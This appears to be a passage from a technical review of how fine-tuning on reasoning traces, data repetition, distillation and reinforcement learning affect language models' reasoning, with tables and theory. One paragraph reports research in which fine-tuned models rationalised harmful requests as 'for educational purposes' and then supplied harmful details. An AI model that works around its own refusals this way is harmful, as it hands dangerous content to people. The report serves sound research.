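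Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, looked for compounding errors in arithmetic that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave student models 400 generated expressions, each with 5 to 15 operations, before and after fine-tuning on long traces. Training on 8,000 traces lengthened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average response from 600 tokens to about 3,600 and lowered its accuracy by 30%. Training on more traces gradually restored the accuracy. Compounding errors would produce this pattern. But length and training changed together, so some other effect of partial training might have made the model both wordier and less accurate.

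### More examples or more passes

Fine-tuning on a modest dataset can improve a capable student model a great deal. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which raised its score from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench. They got similar results with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, here under 5% of the total. They take this as a sign that the student learns a way of working and little new knowledge.

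That inference may hold only for small datasets. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA ended up 13% behind full fine-tuning, which reached 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 examples, the full fine-tuning score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Extending that trend gives about 70% at 2 million examples and 80% at 10 million, or about 4.3 points per doubling of the data. The company did not train on 2 million examples, and the trend can't continue indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%.

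Other models' scores give some idea of whether 70% is realistic. The same post lists 55.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 69.7% for Qwen2.5-14B after DeepSeek trained them on 800,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter student distilled from a later DeepSeek model scored 86%, though DeepSeek did not specify how many examples it used.

The extra examples may not need to be new. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of parameter updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied how often the student saw each example, from 51,200 examples once each to 400 examples 128 times each. The examples came from the public fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model, and covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

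| Passes over the data | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100% |

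The effect is large, and the design if anything favoured the single pass, because the team tuned each model's learning rate on that run. Scores stopped rising at about the point where the student could predict nearly every training token, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this accuracy as a signal to stop training. Loss on held-out examples, the usual signal, would have been misleading because it rose throughout while the benchmark scores improved.

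With repeated passes over the training data, Olmo3-7B learned, among other things, to finish its responses. It finished within 30,000 tokens only 24% of the time after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Unfinished responses have no answer to mark, and the share of finished responses grew by more than accuracy did, so learning to finish could account for most of the accuracy gain.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage from repeating examples with different data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates of 32 examples each. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, and one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. Additional examples still helped when the model saw each one eight times. Eight passes over all 20,000 gave 66.0%, though this run used larger batches and so eight times as much training text.

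The two results are compatible because Kopiczko and colleagues held the amount of training constant, while along the Thinking Machines curve it grows with the data. Repetition is also another reason to be careful with claims that a few hundred examples beat a hundred thousand. Kopiczko and colleagues note that the LIMO team made 15 passes over its 817 examples and the s1K team made five, so some of the apparent benefit of careful selection may come from the repeated passes.

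### What in a trace does the teaching

The exploratory part of a trace matters much more for fine-tuning than the final write-up of the solution. Ren and colleagues took 20,480 mathematics problems with traces from Qwen3-32B and made a second version of the dataset that kept only the write-ups. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 14.7% on AIME 2024 before fine-tuning, 66.0% after training on the full traces, and 17.0% after training on the write-ups alone.

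Some of this gap must come from how much the student writes at test time. In experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, a student trained on long traces averaged 15,902 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 825 before training. To find out what else matters, they took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in several ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

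| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 33% / 67% / 100% of steps shuffled | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |
| 33% / 67% / 100% of steps deleted | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
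| 33% / 67% / 100% of steps swapped for steps from other traces | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. The strongest support comes from the last row, where the traces stayed about as long as before and every step was coherent, yet the student did worse than with no training. The student referred back to steps that did not exist and began a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

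The contrast is less clear than the conclusion suggests, though. Replacing every digit did by far the most harm, so content matters once enough of it is corrupted. Damaging a third of the steps lowered scores about as much as using wrong answers or corrupting 70% of the digits. Two of the four benchmarks are competitions with few problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. A safer reading is that scattered errors in a trace harm student models much less than steps that don't connect.

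Other experiments support the first half of that claim. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher by whether the final answer was right, then trained a separate copy of Olmo3-7B on each group, using equal numbers of traces. After 16 passes, the student trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the student trained on right answers. On AIME 2025, the student trained on wrong answers scored slightly lower. The teacher probably failed on harder problems, and training on those might make up for the errors.

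*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) compared training on traces written by a stronger model with training on solutions written by people. On a set of 500 competition problems, two small student models both scored 23% after training on the model-written traces, against 17% and 19% after training on the human solutions. Even traces with wrong answers could beat the human solutions. Right answers still helped on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The students started near zero and scored 16% to 21% after training on failed traces, compared with 34% to 38% after training on successful ones.

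Chandra and colleagues attribute the advantage of model-written text to its similarity to what the student would write itself. The student's loss on it starts lower, and having a model paraphrase the human solutions improved the results. Ren and colleagues also got poor results from human solutions. When they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on short human solutions to the same mathematics problems as before, its LiveCodeBench score dropped from 37.5% to 20.4%. They attribute the drop to the quality of the solutions, many of which skip steps. A paraphrase may also fill in skipped steps, so the paraphrasing test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

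The student may not even need the trace to be about the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was the log of A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell the algorithm considered and the estimated cost. Because the algorithm is exact, a program can check whether a model's trace is valid. A second dataset paired each maze with the trace of a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path, which did not have to be the shortest.

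| Training mazes | Trace before the path | Same type of maze | Unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching corridors | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching corridors | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on the swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others, so the benefit of the trace must come from something other than its meaning. It might come from the extra computation of writing more tokens, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

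This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that steps borrowed from other traces ruin the training, because each swapped maze trace was a complete, orderly log, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues mixed steps from several arguments inside one trace. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share approached 100%, so a consistent pattern across the training data seems to be what matters. They report largely similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on the mazes. But finding a path through a maze is a much narrower task than solving a competition problem, where later steps often use numbers worked out in earlier ones. Accuracy collapsed when Li, Cao and colleagues replaced every digit, which suggests that the content of the traces is necessary for competition problems.

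### Branching, deduction and length

If structure matters, some correct traces should be better training data than others. Li, Xi and colleagues collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept correct traces for the same problems from two teacher models, an updated DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. All four student models had higher average scores across five mathematics benchmarks when fine-tuned on the gpt-oss traces.

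| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The better traces were also harder for the students to predict. Training loss levelled off at about 0.6 on gpt-oss traces and at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1 traces. This seems to conflict with the idea that a student learns best from text close to its own. Li, Xi and colleagues suggest that the average loss is lower on R1's traces because they contain far more routine tokens, which the student predicts easily and learns little from. On the words that direct the argument, the loss was similar for both teachers, so a low average loss can mean that a trace is padded.

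Another model then labeled every step. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% continued the current one. For gpt-oss, the figures were 22.5% and 74.6%. After proposing a new approach, R1 immediately proposed another in 53% of cases, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students trained on R1's traces learned to do the same and sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored.

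Two experiments test whether branching makes R1's traces worse for training. Randomly deleting 10% of the steps hurt students of gpt-oss more than students of R1, which is expected if many of R1's steps led nowhere. The team also ranked R1's traces by how often their steps contained words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half where these words were least frequent raised its average from 57.4 to 59.6, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2. So branching does some harm, but removing the traces with the most of it closed less than half of the gap to gpt-oss, and other differences between the teachers must account for the rest.

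Branching and length are easy to confuse. When Li, Xi and colleagues removed the longest 20% of R1's traces instead, Qwen3-8B lost 2.9 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.1. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, so discarding them removes the most useful training examples.

The evidence on trace length is mixed. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which training on longer traces gave better results, including on unfamiliar types of problem, and another in which accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. In that study, the best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models, which could explain why experiments with different student models and problems disagree.

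The accuracy of finished models follows a similar curve with the length of their own output. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compares attempts of different lengths by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls, and correct attempts are shorter on average than incorrect ones. A model may write more because it is stuck, so this isn't evidence that long training traces are harmful.

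### When small students get worse

Fine-tuning on long traces can make a small model less accurate. Luo and colleagues trained nine models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 traces, average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 fell across all model families and sizes. Gemma-3-1B lost about three-quarters of its accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

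The effect of more data depended on model size. The 14-billion-parameter model scored well above its starting point with 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored slightly above its own with 32,000. The smallest models never returned to their starting scores. After all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues think that student models learn to imitate the style of long reasoning before they learn to do the reasoning itself. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen responses containing self-questioning rose from under 5% to about 75%, and for two of the models these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. Each extra step added another chance of error. With more training, responses became shorter and more accurate.

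The 16,384-token cap on responses may have made the drop look worse, since a student that hasn't learned to stop gets no credit. More passes over the data might teach it to stop, as they did for Olmo3-7B, but they don't seem to be enough for the smallest students. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models for eight passes over their 20,480 traces. The 14B model improved the most, the 8B and 4B models improved less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Its responses also stayed long. In the repetition experiments, Qwen3-4B peaked after 8 passes and then declined, while Qwen3-8B peaked after 16.

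One proposed remedy is to train small models on shorter traces. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which short traces suited small models better, but that work used only about 8,000 examples. Luo and colleagues' own students did badly with that amount of data, and most recovered with more. For models of 1.5 billion parameters or more, the advice may apply only when data are scarce.

Size is only a rough guide to whether a student is ready to learn from the traces. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started at 1.7% on AIME 2024 and reached only 16.7% with the same traces. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that a better guide is how well the model already does when given several attempts. On a set of olympiad problems, fine-tuned students scored about as well as the original models did with 2 to 16 attempts and a perfect checker to pick the best. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10%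 of the problems even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely helped it.

This fits the idea that SFT mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. But Llama-3.1-8B also reached an average of 50.5% when trained on 500,000 traces from gpt-oss, and only 29.5% with the same number from R1. A weak starting model limits how much a few thousand traces can help, but a large dataset from a suitable teacher can overcome much of that limitation.

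### Memorising or generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) finds that SFT is a poor way to teach transferable skills. Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In the first task, the model must combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through city streets, answering with compass directions in training and with "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks have a text version and an image version. The scores below are for the changed rules, with navigation scored per step.

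| Task | At the start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse at every task under the new rule, while RL with a reward for correct outcomes made it better. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT suggests that the model had learned to give compass directions regardless of the instructions.

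Ren and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SFT on long traces. After a single pass of training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, they too found weak transfer, with small gains in code and science and losses in instruction following. With more passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting level. The table gives the results after eight passes. The last column is for a student trained only on long Countdown traces.

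| Test | Before training | Mathematics traces | Countdown traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 43.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1% | 63.3% | 53.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 61.3% |

The Countdown result is the most informative, because Countdown is nearly the same game as the one Chu and colleagues used. It contains no geometry, programming or science, so the student must have carried over something more general, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. This transfer also depends on the student model: Countdown traces raised InternLM2.5-20B's score on MATH-500 only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

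Several differences in setup could explain the conflict, and the most important is probably the content of the training responses. Chu and colleagues did not train on long traces, so their student learned from correct responses that showed little of the search behind them. Ren and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, since removing the exploratory part of the traces removed most of the gain in mathematics and much of the gain in code and science.

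Training time explains Chu and colleagues' negative result less well than it explains some others. Ren and colleagues showed that stopping after one pass can mean evaluating a student when its performance is lowest, before it recovers, and they say that one earlier study of mathematics training stopped early. Chu and colleagues tested SFT over a range of training budgets and found no recovery. Longer training can also do harm, as when Ren and colleagues' student got worse even at mathematics after 16 passes at a constant, high learning rate.

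The two teams also measured different things. Changing a rule tests whether a student model still follows its instructions when they contradict its training. Moving from mathematics to science tests whether a way of reasoning carries over to a new task that doesn't contradict the old one. A student could apply its reasoning to science and still ignore a changed rule. Ren and colleagues did not repeat the card and navigation experiments, so they have not shown that long traces would prevent that failure.

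They also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, so RL has no automatic advantage. But the comparison doesn't show that SFT generalises better than RL, because the SFT student learned from a stronger teacher's traces and the two runs used different amounts of computation.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the student model already had. The model that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on 17,000 R1 traces scored about the same as before on general knowledge and instruction following, but fell from 42.3% to 33.7% on grade-school mathematics in several languages. Repeating training examples doesn't appear to make such losses worse. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B lost less general knowledge after many passes over 200 examples than after the same number of updates on new examples.

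Safety training is more fragile. Ren and colleagues gave their student models harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. Training on the full traces made all three models much more likely to comply, while training on only the final write-ups had a much smaller effect. Before training, the models often refused in a sentence. After training on full traces, a model would begin with a warning, reason that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then supply the harmful details. Such excuses appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on full traces, compared with 31.0% after training on the write-ups and 6.3% before training. The researchers suspect that the persistence that helps the models with mathematics also leads them to treat refusal as an obstacle to work around.

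## Why a trace carries more signal than a right-or-wrong mark

Outcome-reward RL gives the student one mark per rollout, and that mark carries little information when its value is nearly certain in advance. For a problem the student solves with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong mark conveys on average at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The last column below shows how often a group of 16 rollouts contains no success, which leaves GRPO with no update to make.

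| Success rate | Bits per mark, at most | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.002% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

At a 1% success rate, the student needs 100 attempts on average to get one right. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, one success takes an average of a million tokens. A right-or-wrong mark is just as uninformative on problems the student solves 99% of the time, because its entropy is the same at both rates ($H(0.99) = H(0.01)$).

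A trace can convey far more information than a right-or-wrong mark. According to Thinking Machines Lab, RL provides a fixed number of bits per rollout, while distillation provides a number that grows with the number of tokens. The SFT loss, divided by $\ln 2$ to convert it to bits, gives a rough estimate of that number. The student models that Li, Xi and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces settled at a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 per token, so a 10,000-token trace still held roughly 3,000 to 4,000 bits that those models could not predict.

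Most of those bits are probably not worth learning. Averaged over the teacher's traces, the student's loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term is the randomness in the teacher's choices. If R1 answers the same problem twice, it will word the two traces differently, and even a perfect copy of R1 couldn't predict which wording it will use. Training can shrink only the second term, the gap between the two models, and part of that gap is style. The bit count is therefore an upper limit on what the student can learn from a trace, and the amount of reasoning in the trace may be much smaller.

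*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, starts from the puzzle of why outcome-reward RL works as well as it does, given how little information its rewards carry. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got at most 512 bits per update, one for each rollout, yet its AIME score rose about fivefold.

One likely answer is that a few bits can make a large difference. Picking out one of 1,000 strategies that the student already uses occasionally takes only about 10 bits and could change its accuracy a great deal. Teaching a method that the student never uses would take many more bits. Thinking Machines Lab makes the related point that RL needs a starting model with some chance of success and then makes the successful strategies more likely.

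### Finding the step that failed

Even an informative mark doesn't identify which part of the rollout led to it. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic question. The student learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it applied the operations in the wrong order or miscalculated. Working out which actions were responsible for a result is called credit assignment.

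Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the student gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. The student then succeeds 36% of the time. A failed rollout contains about 1.6 wrong steps on average, so outcome-reward RL lowers the probability of more than 18 correct steps along with them.

Averaging over many rollouts eventually separates good steps from bad ones. Rollouts that get a given step right succeed 38% of the time, and those that get it wrong never do. But the student makes that mistake in only one rollout in 20, so 44% of groups of 16 rollouts don't include it and can't be used to compare the two cases. A label on the step itself would identify the mistake the first time the student made it.

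*Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) compared reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on one label per solution. The training sets ranged from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, with a larger reward model standing in for human labellers, and each trained model picked the best of 500 new solutions. The models trained on step labels picked better at every amount of data. Part of their advantage over models trained on final-answer checks came from false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When the larger model labelled whole solutions instead, which avoids many false positives, the gap narrowed but did not close. The experiment tested only choosing among finished solutions, so it doesn't show how much a student model would gain from training on step labels.

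### Copying what RL has already found

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much faster a student learns the same thing from a dense signal than from a sparse one. The team first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, with no fine-tuning beforehand. They then used the resulting model as the teacher for on-policy distillation into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. Both runs used LoRA adapters of the same size, so the student could in principle reproduce everything the teacher had learned.

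RL took 70 gradient steps to reach its final AIME 2024 score. Distillation reached the same score in under 10, and by then the student's token probabilities nearly matched the teacher's. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, a much larger saving than in steps, because each step also took less computation. RL has to let rollouts run to about full length, since an unfinished response gets no reward, while a teacher can score the first part of a response before the rest is generated. A richer signal per rollout also makes each update less noisy, so smaller batches are enough.

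In a second version of the test, the student trained on a single calculus limit problem for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each and still came close to the teacher's AIME score. A model can't learn to solve competition problems from the answer to one limit, so the useful information must have come from the teacher's token probabilities.

The saving excludes the computation used to train the teacher. The teacher needed 70 steps of RL before the student could copy it, and RL followed by distillation takes more computation than RL alone. The experiment therefore measures how fast a student can copy a strategy, not how fast it can find one. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the result in much the same way, explaining that RL uses most of its computation on search and that distillation can skip the intermediate strategies. The result also comes from one experiment with one model, and the teacher started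 from the same parameters as the student, which should make copying unusually easy.

A dense signal can be worse than a sparse one if it comes from a teacher that has not done the search. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed pool of mathematics problems with checkable answers either to a small student, Qwen3-1.7B, or to its larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. Distillation used first the teacher's text and then the student's own.

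| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from the teacher before its RL | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation from the teacher after its RL | 79.3% | 25.2% |

The teacher supplied a score for every token in both distillation runs, so density alone can't explain the result. The order was the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, at 59.8%, 55.4% and 62.1% on mathematics. Sang and colleagues conclude that scarce problems are best used for RL on the strongest available model, followed by dense transfer to the small one. However, their comparison holds the number of problems fixed but not the computation, and RL on an 8-billion-parameter teacher takes considerably more computation than RL on a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

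### How many examples a learner needs

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) uses learning theory to give a more exact version of the claim that traces help. It models a reasoner as a fixed function that reads a string and outputs the next token. Applying the function $T$ times produces a trace of $T$ tokens, the last of which is the answer. The paper compares a learner that sees only problems and answers during training with one that also sees the tokens in between. Both are tested only on their answers.

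The number of examples each learner needs depends on how flexible the set of candidate functions is. The theory measures this by the VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of binary outputs. For a given accuracy, the requirements grow at most as follows:

$$\text{answers only: } D \cdot T \qquad\qquad \text{full traces: } D \cdot \log T$$

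Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the first bound by ten but the second by only four thirds. This is because the same function produces every token, so a trace of $T$ tokens provides $T$ examples of it, while an answer provides one example of the function applied $T$ times. Joshi and colleagues also prove that for some sets of functions, a learner that sees only answers can't avoid the linear growth. Traces can also make learning computationally easier. If finding a function that fits given next-token examples is practical, so is learning from traces, but finding one that fits the final answers alone may still be intractable.

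*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining dependence on length by showing that, when $D$ is finite, the number of traces needed has an upper bound that doesn't depend on $T$. Without traces, the number of examples needed can grow with $T$ at almost any rate between constant and linear. Long reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a large benefit from traces, since for some sets of functions the answers alone are nearly enough.

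These theorems rest on the strong assumptions that some candidate function reproduces the teacher's traces exactly, with no randomness, and that the learner finds a candidate that fits all the data. The advantage in the bounds also disappears if one only knows that the number of candidates is finite, because the number of examples both learners need is then at most about the logarithm of the number of candidates. A neural network with limited-precision parameters is technically such a case, but the resulting bound is far too large to be useful.

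Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, ask instead how much a particular kind of trace is worth. Take a candidate rule that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. The learner can rule it out only after seeing a problem where it disagrees with the truth. Let $q$ be the largest probability, over all such bad rules, that the rule matches the true trace and the true answer on a random problem. Then

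$$\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon) = -\ln q, \qquad m = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate rules and $m$ is enough examples to eliminate all the bad ones with probability at least $1-\delta$. With answers only, $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$. Suppose that every bad rule gives the wrong answer on just over 1% of problems but writes a different trace on half of them. Then $\mathcal{I} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples with traces than without.

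The gain varied widely between their two simulations. In one, the learner had to identify a simple machine that reads a string of ten symbols and accepts or rejects it, and the trace was the sequence of states the machine passes through. The formula predicted a 600-fold saving, and the measured saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. In the other, each new binary digit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the measured saving was about 5-fold, close to the predicted 6-fold.

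The same formula shows when traces don't help. If the traces are unrelated to how the answer arises, $\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ is no larger than with answers alone, so there is no gain. If no candidate can reproduce the traces, training on them can do worse than ignoring them, because the learner wastes effort trying to fit them. This may partly explain why the smallest students in Luo and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy after training on long traces, although the theory doesn't model neural networks.

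Reproducing the teacher's trace is a different goal from getting the answer right. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies the first and notes that the guarantees for the two can differ. A student can write a valid solution that looks nothing like the teacher's, and it would count as a failure if traces were scored on whether they match.

### Reasoning for longer than the traces

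All of these results come from testing the learner at the reasoning length it trained on, but in use it may have to reason for longer. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, study this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each task is a linear regression, in which the model must infer $D$ hidden weights from $L$ data points. The teacher's trace is the first $K$ steps of gradient descent, which improves a guess a little at a time. A one-layer attention model learns to predict each step from the one before, then runs for more than $K$ steps on new tasks.

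With $M$ training tasks, and when all these numbers except $K$ are large, the model learns the teacher's procedure and can continue it past the training length if

$$\frac{M(K-1)}{D} > \max\left(1, \frac{D}{L}\right)$$

For 100 weights and 200 data points per task, the left side must exceed 1, which takes 101 traces of two steps or 26 traces of five steps. With only 50 data points per task, about twice as many traces are needed. Longer traces can therefore replace additional problems, but only because each step in this model shows the procedure applied to a new kind of state. Takanami and Pehlevan point out that if successive steps are redundant, a model may learn more from shorter traces from more varied tasks.

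Below the threshold, errors in long reasoning can accumulate or amplify. They accumulate when the model adds a similar error at every step and never corrects it, so the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. They amplify when each step multiplies the existing error, so the error grows exponentially. In some cases with few data points, the error stays bounded.

When each task has fewer data points than weights, adding traces first moves the model from accumulation to amplification, and only later to stable reasoning. More training data therefore makes long reasoning worse before it gets better. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest this may explain the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw when fine-tuning on long traces. Small attention models closer to those in real systems showed the same pattern. The comparison with language models is still loose, because the teacher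 in this setup never branches, backtracks or makes a mistake.

### When marks on the final answer are enough

One theoretical result seems to contradict the case for denser rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that RL from outcome rewards needs more data than RL from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant situations well enough.

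Their method recovers the missing step rewards from the totals. Given $n$ recorded rollouts of $T$ steps each, with total reward $R_i$ for rollout $i$, it looks for a step reward $r$ whose sums match the totals:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) - R_i \right)^2$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_{i,t}$ is the action taken there. If many rollouts pass through the same situation and then do different things, the differences in their totals reveal what each part was worth. The error in predicting how well a new policy will do is at most about

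$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded policy did.

This is consistent with the results of Joshi and colleagues, because the two teams vary different things. Joshi and colleagues' answer-only learner sees no reasoning steps, while the learner that Jia and colleagues study sees every step and lacks only the scores. A student in outcome-reward RL is like the second learner, since it has the full text of its own rollouts. But it doesn't have a stronger model's text, so it also misses the benefit that traces provide in Joshi and colleagues' theory.

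The polynomial factor and the coverage condition both matter a great deal for long traces. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data requirement in the bound by eight, even if $C$ stays the same. When a language model writes token by token, the situation at each step is all of the text so far. Two rollouts that differ in one early word never share a situation again, so $C$ has to be measured over entire rollouts. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to write each token of some rollout, it is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole rollout when the rollout has 1,000 tokens, and more than $10^{43}$ times as likely when it has 10,000. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their condition reduces to coverage of whole rollouts in this setting.

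The theorem also assumes that the rollouts have already been recorded. A student that must find good solutions for itself faces a harder problem, which Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcome rewards when a similar coverage condition holds, though it relies on an optimisation they describe as computationally inefficient in general. They also construct a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed to learn it grows exponentially with $d$ under outcome rewards, but only as about $d^2$ with a reward at each step.

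So right-or-wrong marks may contain enough information in principle and still be a poor way to train. GRPO relies on averaging instead of solving for the hidden step rewards, and at a 1% success rate most groups contain no successes to learn from. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms, not from a basic shortage of information. If so, denser rewards should help most when rollouts are long and successes are rare, and much less on problems the student already solves half the time.

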